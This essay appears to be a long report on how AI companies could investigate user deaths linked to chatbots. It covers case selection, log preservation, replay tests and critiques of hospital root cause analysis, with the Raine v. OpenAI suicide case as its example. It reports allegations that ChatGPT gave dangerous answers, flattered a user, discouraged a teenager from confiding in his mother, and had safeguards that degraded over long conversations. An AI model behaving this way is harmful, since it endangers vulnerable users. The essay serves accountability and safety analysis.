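In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Particle News. The same share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer calculated that there were 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third.

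About 1,400 of those 800 million users would be expected to die by suicide in a week. Even if all 1,400 had told ChatGPT about their plans, which is very unlikely, more than 850 users would have had such conversations for each one who died. A conversation about suicidal plans is a good reason to respond carefully, but it does little to predict who will die that week.

Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users would also take reviewers 100,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 2,500 people.

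The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI, which designed the detection method, has acknowledged its limits. When a condition is this rare, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 0.15 per cent of users are planning suicide, and a classifier catches nine in ten of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 1.9 million people a week, over 40 per cent of them wrongly.

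### Choosing which deaths to investigate

A workable rule for selecting cases has to combine outcome and exposure. Outcome alone is not enough, because most of the 1,550 users who die each week may have asked ChatGPT only for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. Selecting by exposure alone would bring in more than a million people a week, nearly all of them alive.

For example, a company could investigate whenever it learns that a user has died or suffered severe or permanent harm, if in the previous 90 days the user had written to the chatbot about something connected with that harm or used it very heavily. This would cover suicides and also medical cases, such as that of a user who asked about tapering a medicine and later had a fatal seizure. The 90-day period is a judgement call, but a shorter one would be hard to defend because some of the lawsuits describe months of conversation.

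Some research supports the heavy-use criterion. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely or unwell people use chatbots more, but heavy users are a sensible group to examine either way.

The rule shouldn't require evidence that the chatbot behaved badly, or depend on whether a classifier flagged the user at the time. Staff should search the stored conversations after they learn of the death, because if they rely on the earlier flags, they will overlook the same people the classifier did. The company should also set the threshold in advance, as hospitals do with their scoring rules.

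An invented example shows how much investigator time different rules for choosing cases might require. Suppose a company learns of 1,000 suicides among its users in a year. In 50 of them, a full investigation would find that the chatbot's replies were a contributing factor, meaning that they made the death more likely but were not enough to cause it on their own. Each investigation takes 80 hours, so one investigator can complete 20 a year.

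| Rule for investigating a known death | Deaths investigated | Investigators needed | Contributing cases missed (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit or press coverage | 20 | 1 | 35 |
| Narrow: wrote about suicide in the last 7 days | 160 | 8 | 20 |
| Broad: wrote about suicide in the last 90 days, or used the chatbot very heavily | 300 | 15 | 5 |
| Every known death | 1,000 | 50 | 0 |

In this example, moving from the narrow rule to the broad one takes seven more investigators and finds 15 more cases. Investigating everyone takes another 35 investigators and finds only five more cases. The broad rule seems the best tradeoff, though different assumptions could change that.

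A company can test its rule by investigating a random sample of the deaths the rule excludes. Under the narrow rule, a random tenth of the 840 excluded deaths would include about two of the missed cases, enough to suggest that the threshold is too strict.

All these rules apply only to deaths the company knows about. If 81,000 users die by suicide in a year and the company hears of 1,000, it has missed almost 99 per cent of them before anyone applies a threshold. Better reporting channels might therefore help more than a better rule. Matching accounts against official death records would find many more deaths but raise privacy problems.

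### When only lawsuits and headlines count

The rule in the table that takes the least work is also the easiest for a company to adopt by default, because its lawyers and press officers will look at the cases it selects anyway. Even if all 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI concerned suicides in a single year, they would account for fewer than one in 2,000 of the expected deaths.

They are also unrepresentative, because whether a case comes to light depends heavily on what a grieving family is able to do. Reiley is a journalist and could write about her daughter's death herself. Most parents cannot do that, and a user who lived alone may have nobody to look through their account.

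Lawyers and reporters are also more likely to take up a case if the transcript contains a shocking reply. Suppose a chatbot listens sympathetically for months but never suggests that the user confide in anyone. No single message would be newsworthy, but this pattern could contribute to more deaths than shocking replies do. A company that learned only from lawsuits would fix the shocking replies without addressing the pattern.

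Investigating only after a lawsuit also gives the company a reason to avoid finding out what happened. If a family never sees the transcript and so doesn't sue, the company doesn't investigate.

### Sampling near misses and grouping repeats

Near misses are too numerous to investigate one by one, so a company should take a random sample. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen conversations a week in which a user seemed to be planning suicide, and find no seriously harmful replies, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 1 per cent (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size). But 1 per cent of 1.2 million users is 12,000 people, so thousands of people a week could still be receiving seriously harmful replies.

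A second sample should come from long conversations that no classifier flagged, because the first won't include incidents the classifiers missed. Reviewers should use priority scores like those in RCA² to choose the worst examples from both samples for full investigation. They should treat the label "near miss" as provisional, because the company often won't know whether the person survived.

The samples also let investigators compare users who died with living users. Finding that 60 per cent of the users who died had talked to the chatbot late at night would mean little if 60 per cent of living users in similar distress had done the same.

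Some cases will closely resemble earlier ones. The AI Incident Database groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first one reported. A company could group its cases in a similar way and analyse a shared fault once instead of in every case. But it should still count every person and reconstruct every conversation, because deaths that look alike may have different contributing factors. If another case appears after the company fixes the fault, it should reopen the whole group, since the fix may have failed or the original diagnosis may have been wrong.

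## Reconstructing what happened in a conversation

After choosing a case, a company first has to preserve the evidence. The records behind a chatbot's reply are spread across many systems, some of which delete their data on a schedule, whereas a hospital keeps a patient's chart for years.

### What to save on the first day

The transcript should cover every conversation on the account, with timestamps, uploaded images and any replies the user asked the chatbot to regenerate.

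A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote but not why. To work out why, the investigator also needs the exact model version and its settings, the *system prompt* (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), and the stored memory (the notes about the user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next). All of these change, so the company should save each one as it stood on every relevant date.

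Companies also test changes on some users before releasing them to everyone, so two people using ChatGPT on the same evening may be talking to different versions. OpenAI released the overly flattering update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, to the public two weeks after Adam Raine died. Only the experiment records could show whether he received it earlier, during testing.

Other records concern the safeguards around the model, including the classifier scores for each message, the thresholds in force, and the routing (the automatic choice of which model answers each message). If a person reviewed a flagged conversation, the company should save what that reviewer saw and decided. It should also save the test results, objections and approvals behind the model's release. These release records are often scattered across emails and chat channels, and staff may not think of them as evidence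 about a user's death.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component by default, along with a log of what changed in each new version. They also want developers to keep the model's reasoning traces, the text that some models write before answering. These can reveal a false assumption, although they do not always match how the model reached its answer.

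One named person should copy all this to a store that the product teams cannot alter, and note what was already missing.

### What deletion and privacy rules remove

According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to store nothing for some approved business customers. A company that kept its classifier and routing logs for only 30 days would have erased the records of Adam's last conversation by 11 May 2025, more than three months before his parents sued on 26 August.

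OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, so a user who deletes conversations to hide them from relatives may also remove the main evidence of what the chatbot wrote.

In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to preserve the relevant evidence. It should therefore stop routine deletion when it receives a letter from a family's lawyer, but it needs its own rule for stopping deletion when it hears of a death in some other way. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a right to erasure, except for data needed in legal claims. The EU's general rules protect the living relatives and friends whom the user wrote about but not the dead, though member states can add their own rules for dead people's data.

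Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. A chatbot company could, for example, automatically extend the period when a classifier repeatedly flags a user for self-harm. The drawback is that the company would hold the most intimate conversations of its most vulnerable users for longest. Restricting access to the review team and setting a firm deletion date would reduce the risk. With those limits, keeping the logs longer seems better than learning nothing from a death.

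In a copyright case, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) opposed handing over chats from users who had "no role or stake in this case" and no chance to object. That argument is much weaker for a review of one person's death, which needs only that person's account, than for the comparison samples of living users.

A family may also want a model deleted. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* that the Raines asked the court to order the deletion of models built from conversations with Adam and other minors without proper safeguards. If such an order covered the version Adam used, nobody could run his conversation through it again. A court could avoid this by letting the company keep one sealed copy for investigation.

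### Sorting the possible causes

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software. It sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups.

*System factors* are features of the AI system that stay the same from one user to the next. They include its training data, the feedback it learned from, its system prompt and its *scaffolding*, which is the ordinary code that connects the model to filters, memory and other tools. In May 2025, for example, a change to its system prompt led Grok, xAI's chatbot, to bring up a claim about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

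*Contextual factors* are specific to the occasion. They include the user's request, the information available to the model and the tools it could use. For example, the request may have been unclear, or the user's instructions may have conflicted with the developer's.

*Cognitive errors* are visible flaws in how the system handled the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. A chatbot might overlook a message about suicide, take it for a joke, recognise the danger but choose to continue, or decide to show a crisis line and fail to do so. The term describes behaviour and does not assume the model thinks like a person.

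The groups are useful because they call for different fixes. Better detection may help if a chatbot missed a warning, but a more sensitive classifier would make little difference if the chatbot detected the danger and continued because its instructions required it to.

However, the framework needs several changes before investigators can use it for a death like Adam's. It has no category for the user's condition, such as an illness, a bereavement or a week without sleep. An investigator has to add one, and should treat these as circumstances the product ought to have been able to handle, just as staff on a psychiatric ward expect patients to be unwell. Listing a user's despair as a factor does not make the user responsible for the chatbot's replies.

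A chatbot's error may be a pattern across many replies, whereas an agent's often occurs within one task. Reviewers should therefore rate whole weeks of a chatbot's conversations as well as single messages.

The framework also barely covers management. Ezell and colleagues mention an aviation scheme that starts with organisational influences and poor supervision, and a chatbot review needs those levels too, because somebody decided when to launch the model and how many people would read flagged chats. Finally, an "error" is hard to identify when the user only wants companionship and has set no task. The best available standard is the company's written rules for the model on the day of the conversation, though the rules themselves may have been at fault.

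### Raine v. OpenAI

The fullest public account of one conversation is the *First Amended Complaint* by the Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, which presents one side's case. The table leaves out much of the detail and adds the questions reviewers would ask.

| Date | What the Raines allege | What a review would ask |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT refuse self-harm requests. The new rule told it to stay in the conversation without encouraging self-harm. OpenAI also squeezed months of safety testing into a week. | Who approved the rule, how did they test it, and did anyone object? |
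| December 2024 | Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, told it that the possibility of suicide calmed him. It responded with reassurance. | Did the reply follow the rules in force? How did the classifier score his message? |
| February 2025 | OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told ChatGPT to "take extra care". | Did replies to other users get worse after the same date? |
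| March 2025 | Adam told ChatGPT about suicide attempts. It sometimes suggested help but went on answering dangerous questions, and advised him against confiding in his mother. | Which safeguards ran after each disclosure? Could any of them have alerted a person? |
| 11 April 2025 | Hours before he died, Adam sent a photograph that OpenAI's moderation tool scored at 0 per cent for self-harm risk. ChatGPT's reply acknowledged what he meant. | Why did the tool miss it? Could it take the earlier messages into account? |

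The Raines allege that Adam's use of ChatGPT rose steeply after the February rule change. His distress was also growing, so it's impossible to tell from his conversations alone how much of the increase came from the change and how much from his distress. A rule change affects all users, so OpenAI could check whether ChatGPT's replies to other users in distress changed on the same date.

In their complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline".

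The complaint presents these scores as OpenAI's own real-time records, but they may have been calculated later. The figure of 377 already appeared in the original complaint, before the family could have obtained much from OpenAI through the court. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run the transcript through it themselves. In that case, the scores would show what the tool could detect, but not what OpenAI's systems detected at the time. Reviewers could settle this quickly by checking the logs.

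If the scores date from the time, the next question is what each one triggered. More than half of the flags were at or below 50 per cent. A company might reasonably ignore a single message at that level, but not twenty a week from one 16-year-old. A safeguard that judges each message separately will miss that pattern even if every score is accurate.

Some dates also need checking against the logs. The complaint dates the same exchange about Adam's parents to five days before his death in one passage and to one day before it in another. Press accounts also contain errors, such as the wrong year for his death in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The AI Incident Database's public entry for the case, *Incident 1192* (2025), dates the start of his conversations about suicide to January rather than December.

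OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT caused it. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. MLex reports that Adam had also told ChatGPT that he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that OpenAI attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" of the product and relied on its user agreement.

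OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family's excerpts "require more context" and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and accused the company of trying "to find fault in everyone else".

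Much of what each side says could be true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between, and the complaint itself describes ChatGPT doing both. The count of 100 measures how often ChatGPT suggested help, not what effect the suggestions had. To interpret it, a reviewer would list every message in which Adam disclosed a risk, record whether ChatGPT suggested help, and read the next ten replies.

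Earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant too, but they do not absolve the product, because a bad reply matters most for a person already at risk. A chat history also cannot prove that ChatGPT played no part in a death, because it contains only what Adam typed and what ChatGPT answered.

An answer to a lawsuit is also a poor substitute for a review because its purpose is to win. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that denial after an AI incident can delay the feedback that regulators, courts and the public need, and so prolong people's exposure to the harm. The court process has been slow as well. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California joined the Raines' suit to 11 others, over the family's objection, and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). A review that began when the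 Raines sued would have been due around the end of October 2025 under the hospital deadline of 45 business days.

### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work best in short, common exchanges. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks the rules. A spokesperson repeated the point to Gizmodo the next day, saying that in long interactions "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (*OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*).

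The admission describes ChatGPT in general, so it makes the Raines' account more plausible but does not establish what happened in Adam's conversations. To find out, a review would have to compare ChatGPT's replies to similar disclosures early and late in the record.

Edelson PC also cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o responded acceptably to requests for self-harm instructions 100 per cent of the time in tests with a single prompt, but only 73.5 per cent of the time in tests with several turns of dialogue. The second set of tests may have been harder in other ways, so length might not account for the whole drop. Even so, the perfect score on single prompts was a poor guide to how GPT-4o would behave in a longer exchange.

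In February 2026, OpenAI announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described updates in May aimed at risk that emerges gradually.

### The replay test

A *replay test* estimates how often a chatbot would make the same mistake in the same situation, which a hospital cannot measure for a nurse who missed a warning. Investigators take the recorded conversation up to one important message, restore the model version, system prompt, memory and settings from that day, and generate many new replies. Trained raters then judge each reply against rules written beforehand, ideally without knowing which reply the user actually received.

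Suppose 12 of 200 replies are harmful. The estimated rate is 6 per cent. Because the 200 replies are only a sample of what the model might write, the true rate could be higher or lower, and a 95 per cent interval is about 3.5 to 10 per cent. A smaller test would be much less precise. If 1 of 20 replies were harmful, the estimate would be 5 per cent, but the interval would be about 1 to 24 per cent.

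If a user reached 40 such moments over several months, and each carried an independent 6 per cent chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92 per cent. Real replies are not independent, since one bad answer stays in the conversation and may make the next more likely. Even so, a failure rate that looks tolerable for one reply can be unacceptable for someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

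Replays can also help identify contributing factors. Investigators can repeat the test with the memory switched off, with an older system prompt, or with only the user's latest message. If the full conversation produced 12 harmful replies in 200 runs and the latest message alone produced 3, the length or content of the earlier conversation probably made the model less safe. The same method can test a fix before release.

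The test measures the model's tendency to give harmful replies, not the cause of the death. The investigators already know what the chatbot wrote to this user. From a result of 6 per cent, they can conclude that the reply was neither a fluke nor typical behaviour. They can't conclude that there is a 6 per cent chance the chatbot contributed to the death, because the test reruns only the model. Nobody can find out what the user would have done after a better reply.

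Investigators should test one reply at a time. If the new reply differs from the original, the user's next recorded message no longer fits, because the user was answering the original. Investigators could use a second model to play the user from that point on, but the results would depend on how realistically it imitates someone in crisis.

The test also depends on the first day's work, because without the original memory or system prompt, investigators are testing a different product. Ezell and colleagues suggest secure programmes that would let outside investigators work with the original model version when an incident is serious enough to justify it. Outsiders currently have to use whatever version is on sale, as the Raines' lawyers did. Edelson said his team had tested several chatbots and found the problem worse with GPT-4o, especially in the paid version, Gizmodo reports. This finding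 is hard to assess without the number of runs and the scoring rules.

### What the family can add

Suicide researchers use a method called the *psychological autopsy* to reconstruct a person's health, relationships, losses and state of mind in the months before death. Edwin Shneidman and colleagues in Los Angeles developed it in the 1950s to help the coroner when the manner of death was uncertain. An interviewer talks to relatives, friends and clinicians, usually some months after the death, and combines their accounts with medical, school or work records.

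Interviewing relatives would fill the largest gap in a chatbot company's evidence. Relatives may know whether the person had stopped sleeping, changed medication, lost a job or started seeing a new therapist, and whether the person ever called the crisis line that the chatbot recommended. They can also say whether the person was using other chatbots or online forums, which no single company's logs would show.

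In Adam's case, OpenAI points to his statements that he had reached out to people he trusted. Those statements are evidence of how he felt, but only the people around him can say what they saw and heard. An interviewer should ask them gently, without suggesting they should have noticed. The transcript can also correct the family's understanding of what happened, though how much of it relatives may read is a separate legal question.

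Psychological autopsies have well-known weaknesses. Critics doubt that interviews with other people are enough to diagnose a mental disorder in someone who has died. Relatives remember selectively and disagree with one another, and grief makes some events seem more significant than they did at the time. Reviewers of a transcript have a similar difficulty, because a warning looks more obvious once they know how the conversation ended. Interviewing several people and recording their disagreements gives a more reliable account than choosing the most coherent story.

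The interviewer should be a clinician independent of the company and its lawyers, and should explain at the start who will see the answers and whether a court could obtain them. Families should be free to refuse. Some will because they are suing, and the reviewers then have to state which questions they could not answer.

### Whether there was a duty to act

The Joint Commission counts a failure to act as a cause only where there was already a duty to act. This rule is fairly easy to apply on a hospital ward. If a nurse has orders to check a patient every 15 minutes and misses a check, the omission counts, but a visitor's failure to look in on the same patient does not.

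This rule matters only for the Raines' allegations about omissions. As far as the public record shows, nobody at OpenAI read the flagged messages, nobody alerted Adam's parents, and ChatGPT never ended the conversation. If ChatGPT gave Adam dangerous information or discouraged him from talking to his mother, those replies were actions, and a reviewer can list them as contributing factors without asking whether anyone had a duty to act.

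The case for a duty is that a developer, unlike a passing visitor, designed the product, profits from its use and may hold months of warnings that nobody else can see. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for another user, includes a claim of "negligent undertaking", the legal idea that someone who takes on a protective task must perform it with reasonable care. On that view, a company that scans messages for suicide risk and promises to guide people towards help has taken on such a task. Since January 2026, California has also required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. It is arguable whether that requirement covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and it came too late to create a duty to Adam.

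On the other side, American law generally does not require people to rescue others unless they have a special relationship, such as a hospital's with its patients. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court ruled that church counsellors who were not therapists had no legal duty to refer a suicidal man to professional help. A chatbot company can argue that it has even less of a relationship with its users. Law360 reports that OpenAI denied a duty to warn in the Florida shooting case, although that case concerns harm to third parties. A broad duty could also push companies to wrongly report large numbers of people, and users who expect a chatbot to alert someone may stop confiding in it.

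The argument for a duty seems stronger when a company has strong, repeated warnings about one user, particularly a child, than when it has a single ambiguous message. Courts may take years to decide, and could reach different answers in different states.

A review can use the policies and public promises the company had in place on the date of the event as its standard. If a policy required a person to read certain flags within an hour and nobody did, that omission is a contributing factor.

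Applied strictly, though, this approach favours companies that promise little. In early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm, so a reviewer might conclude that nobody had a duty to notice Adam's messages and record no failure. A better review would record the missing duty as a finding, such as "no policy assigned anyone to read repeated self-harm flags from a minor", and require a senior leader to decide whether to create that duty.

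## Where root cause analysis fails and what has replaced it

A team can reconstruct an event accurately and still fail to prevent the next one. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. Staff noticed the mistake and safely repeated the procedure. Reviewers found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon there chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

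The new protocol had made one person responsible but had not made it harder to pick up the wrong lens. Critics of root cause analysis have documented many similar failures. Some of their criticisms are even more serious for an AI company, while others are easier for it to address.

### One cause at the end of one path

Peerally and colleagues think the first problem with root cause analysis is its name, because "root cause" implies that there is only one, or at most a few. Reviewers then tend to describe a simple chain of events and leave out conditions that acted together. AHRQ PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from a US government health agency, notes that some people prefer the term "systems analysis".

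The popular "five whys" technique, which comes from Toyota's factories, makes this worse. A team asks why a problem happened, then asks why about the answer, and so on five times. The Joint Commission and other bodies promote it. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) applies it to a patient who received someone else's medicine. Nobody had checked the patient's wristband, because it was missing, because the printer was broken, because a label had jammed, because the printer was badly designed. A second team could just as reasonably start from the fact that two patients with similar names shared a room, and trace that through a shortage of nurses and an outbreak of norovirus to a workplace culture of getting the job done no matter what.

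Card's full diagram of this incident has 30 causal paths and more than 75 causes and contributing factors. A team using the five whys would act on one or possibly two of these causes, less than 3 per cent of the total. The technique also directs the team to the last cause in the chain, which is often the wrong place to act. A bar-code reader that blocks the medicine until a nurse scans the wristband would probably prevent more errors than a better printer. Card wants hospitals to abandon the five whys but still thinks RCA can be worthwhile with other tools, such as causal tree diagrams.

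A reader can check a report for this fault by diagramming the causes it lists. If they form a single chain, the team probably stopped investigating too early.

AI companies are under more pressure than hospitals to settle on one cause, because lawsuits give both sides a reason to do so. Lawyers for the user's family emphasise the chatbot, while the company's lawyers emphasise the user's earlier illness. Engineers can also settle on one cause without meaning to. If they trace a harmful reply to a classifier that judged each message separately, they may build a better classifier and never ask who approved the model's instructions. However, they can use replay tests to check several explanations.

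### Knowing how it ended

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was, once we know it happened. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time. Robert Caplan and colleagues demonstrated outcome bias in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in a set of real cases. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary, and others read an otherwise identical version in which it was permanent. The share who rated the care as appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

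Reviewers of a death already know the outcome and which warning turned out to matter, so they look for the person who missed it and often stop when they find someone. Their reports typically use phrases such as "should have noticed" and "failed to recognise". A better report would explain what the staff could see at the time and why their actions made sense to them.

Hindsight bias may be worse for AI companies than for hospitals. An investigator may read six months of someone's conversations in an afternoon, already knowing that the person died, whereas a classifier may have scored each message separately, among millions of others. But a company can also reduce the bias more easily. It can remove the end of the transcript, mix it with transcripts from living users in similar distress, and ask raters which users worry them most. If the raters can't pick out the person who died, the company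 has little basis for calling the death foreseeable. The chatbot's replies may still have been bad, and raters can judge them separately.

Outcomes also influence which events an organisation investigates at all. *Closing investigations* (Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 49 staff at six trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service (NHS). Until 2023, national rules required trusts to choose which incidents to investigate mainly by how much harm resulted. One trust wrote 44 reports on pressure ulcers in a single year, often with the same five or six contributing factors. Meanwhile, staff could miss subtler signs of danger, such as a sudden rise in falls on one ward, because no single fall was serious enough to require investigation.

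### Deadlines and colleagues

Those rules also gave trusts 60 working days to complete most investigations. Regulators and the bodies that paid for care checked whether trusts met the deadline, so managers checked too. One patient safety team member described the priority to Mesinioti and colleagues as "it needs to be green as opposed to anything else", meaning completed. Many investigators did the work on top of a full-time job, and some had no training. Families often had little part beyond receiving the final report.

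A deadline encourages shallow work because an outsider can easily see whether a report is late but not whether it is shallow. One warning sign is an action plan that lists only tasks staff can finish quickly, such as sending a memo or holding a team meeting, and sets no date for checking whether they helped.

AI companies have the opposite problem: nobody outside the company sets a deadline, so a review can drag on until the model has been retired and the engineers have changed jobs. The 45 business days that American hospitals get would be a reasonable limit for an AI company's first findings. But the company should keep the case open, even after the report is finished, until it has checked whether its changes worked.

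Independence is a harder problem. Local teams usually carry out hospital reviews, and they must go on working with the people they investigate. Their own managers may have made some of the decisions in question. Peerally and colleagues write that such teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", one that everyone can accept and that the organisation has the means to address. If the findings cover only junior staff, the patient and outside suppliers, the team may have avoided examining its own leaders.

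AI companies would probably find this criticism the hardest to answer. The people who understand a model best usually work for the company that built it and may own shares in that company. A finding that a rushed launch contributed to a death could implicate the chief executive. Without an accreditor or a public investigator, no outsider would notice if the company removed the finding from the final draft.

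Bringing in outsiders also has drawbacks. Some of the people Mesinioti and colleagues interviewed thought that the staff who had been involved, and who knew the most, were sometimes excluded for the sake of objectivity. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* (Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues, 2025) describes an older British review process in which two senior clinicians from outside the trust led a discussion with the team that had treated the patient. An AI company could adopt a similar compromise by appointing an outside clinician and an outside safety investigator to lead the review and write the findings, while its engineers supplied the evidence and corrected technical errors.

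### What reviewers recommend

Researchers who count the recommendations in RCA reports have repeatedly found that most depend on staff remembering to do better. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 reviews from one large American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 proposed any solutions, and training was the most common type. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one review team decided that the hospital's counting policy was "effective as written" and proposed to re-emphasise it at staff meetings.

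*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) used a version of the action hierarchy, which ranks fixes from weak to strong, to rate every recommendation in 214 reports from Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes over two years. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation* (Lea, Lawton and colleagues, 2023) combined 11 studies from 171 hospitals, including the American and Hong Kong studies.

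| Study | Reviews | Recommendations | Strong | Weak | Training or education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg and colleagues | 302 | 499 | Not rated | Not rated | 20% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 214 | 760 | 2% | 82% | 61% |
| Lea and colleagues | 2,818 | 4,579 | 5% | 46% | 27% |

The American study's abstract gives 731 solutions, but its results give 499, which fits the reported average of 4.7 per review. Lea and colleagues could not place 29 per cent of their recommendations on the hierarchy, about half of them because the wording was too vague. Of those they could place, 7 per cent were strong and 65 per cent were weak.

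The Hong Kong reports suggest one reason for the weak recommendations. Staff behaviour accounted for 46 per cent of the causes reviewers listed, and nearly a third of all causes were failures to follow a policy. Many reports described these failures as violations even though the person had forgotten a step. If a team thinks the cause was forgetfulness, a reminder looks like the obvious solution. The hospitals' head office had last run RCA training in 2009, so most of the reviewers had probably never learned to look further.

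None of the 11 studies described a method for getting from causes to recommendations. Teams had a procedure for working out what went wrong, but apparently had to improvise when deciding what to do about it. Hospitals also implement only 45 to 70 per cent of the actions they plan, according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues.

These studies classify recommendations by type but don't measure their effect on patients. Lea and colleagues found little evidence for the hierarchies, which mostly come from other industries, so rating a fix "weak" is only a prediction that it won't work. Kellogg and colleagues show that cases of objects left in patients kept occurring over the eight years, even though each one was reviewed. But they don't compare the number of cases with the number of operations, so the reviews may have made such cases rarer without ending them.

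Readers can usually spot weak recommendations by their verbs, such as "remind", "reinforce", "share" and "raise awareness". A chatbot company's equivalent is a promise to "continue strengthening safeguards".

### When the fix belongs to someone else

Even a team that identifies a strong fix may be unable to make it. *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine* (Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost, 2008) describes a nurse who connected a tube meant for a patient's spine to a vein, delivering a potentially lethal anaesthetic into the bloodstream. The hospital's reviewers saw that the equipment's design made this mistake possible but thought redesigning it was beyond their scope, so they recommended training staff to use it.

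Between 1999 and 2007, a national reporting system in the United States received 1,600 reports of the same mistake with a device. Many presumably led to separate reviews at different hospitals. Changing the device would have been more effective than teaching clinicians at more than 6,000 hospitals to be careful with it, but changing it would have required hospitals, manufacturers and professional societies to act together. Peerally and colleagues call this the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a danger and none of them is responsible for removing it. For example, a report may blame a supplier's product but assign every action to the hospital's own staff.

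An AI company can meet this criticism much more easily than a hospital can, because it both makes and operates the system. If OpenAI finds that ChatGPT's memory feature contributed to a harmful reply, it can change the feature for everyone. It therefore has less excuse than a hospital for relying on reminders. Some contributing factors will still be outside its control, such as a crisis line that nobody answered or an app that another business built on its model.

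The misconnected tubes also show why it helps to pool cases. A hospital that sees such an error once in ten years may blame the nurse, whereas someone who sees hundreds of reports will suspect the connector. If a team's report doesn't mention any earlier cases, even to note that a search found none, the team probably looked at its own case in isolation.

An AI company can pool its own cases more easily than any hospital system can. Once it suspects a fault, it can search other users' conversations for the same pattern, subject to its privacy rules. Sharing cases between companies would be harder, because their lawyers would worry about what might come out in court.

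### Is RCA done badly, or can it not work?

Much of this criticism is about hospitals carrying out RCA badly, a problem that more time, training and independence might fix. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) examined a year of work by 20 staff committees at a French university hospital. Of 91 analyses, only 23 per cent covered all seven areas that the hospital's method required, which is too few to test the method fairly. Only 38 per cent stated how the team had collected its evidence, and only 26 per cent of the planned actions had a deadline.

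RCA is also hard to judge as a whole because the name covers so many different procedures. *What are the experiences of team members involved in root cause analysis?* (2023) reports more than 40 RCA techniques in healthcare.

A more radical criticism is that RCA cannot establish what caused a harm, even when experts carry it out, because a single case has no comparison group. Reviewers can list ten conditions that preceded a death, but they can't tell from that case alone which ones contributed to it, or whether the same conditions were present on many days when nobody died. On this view, an RCA produces hypotheses, and hospitals are wrong to act on them as if they were conclusions.

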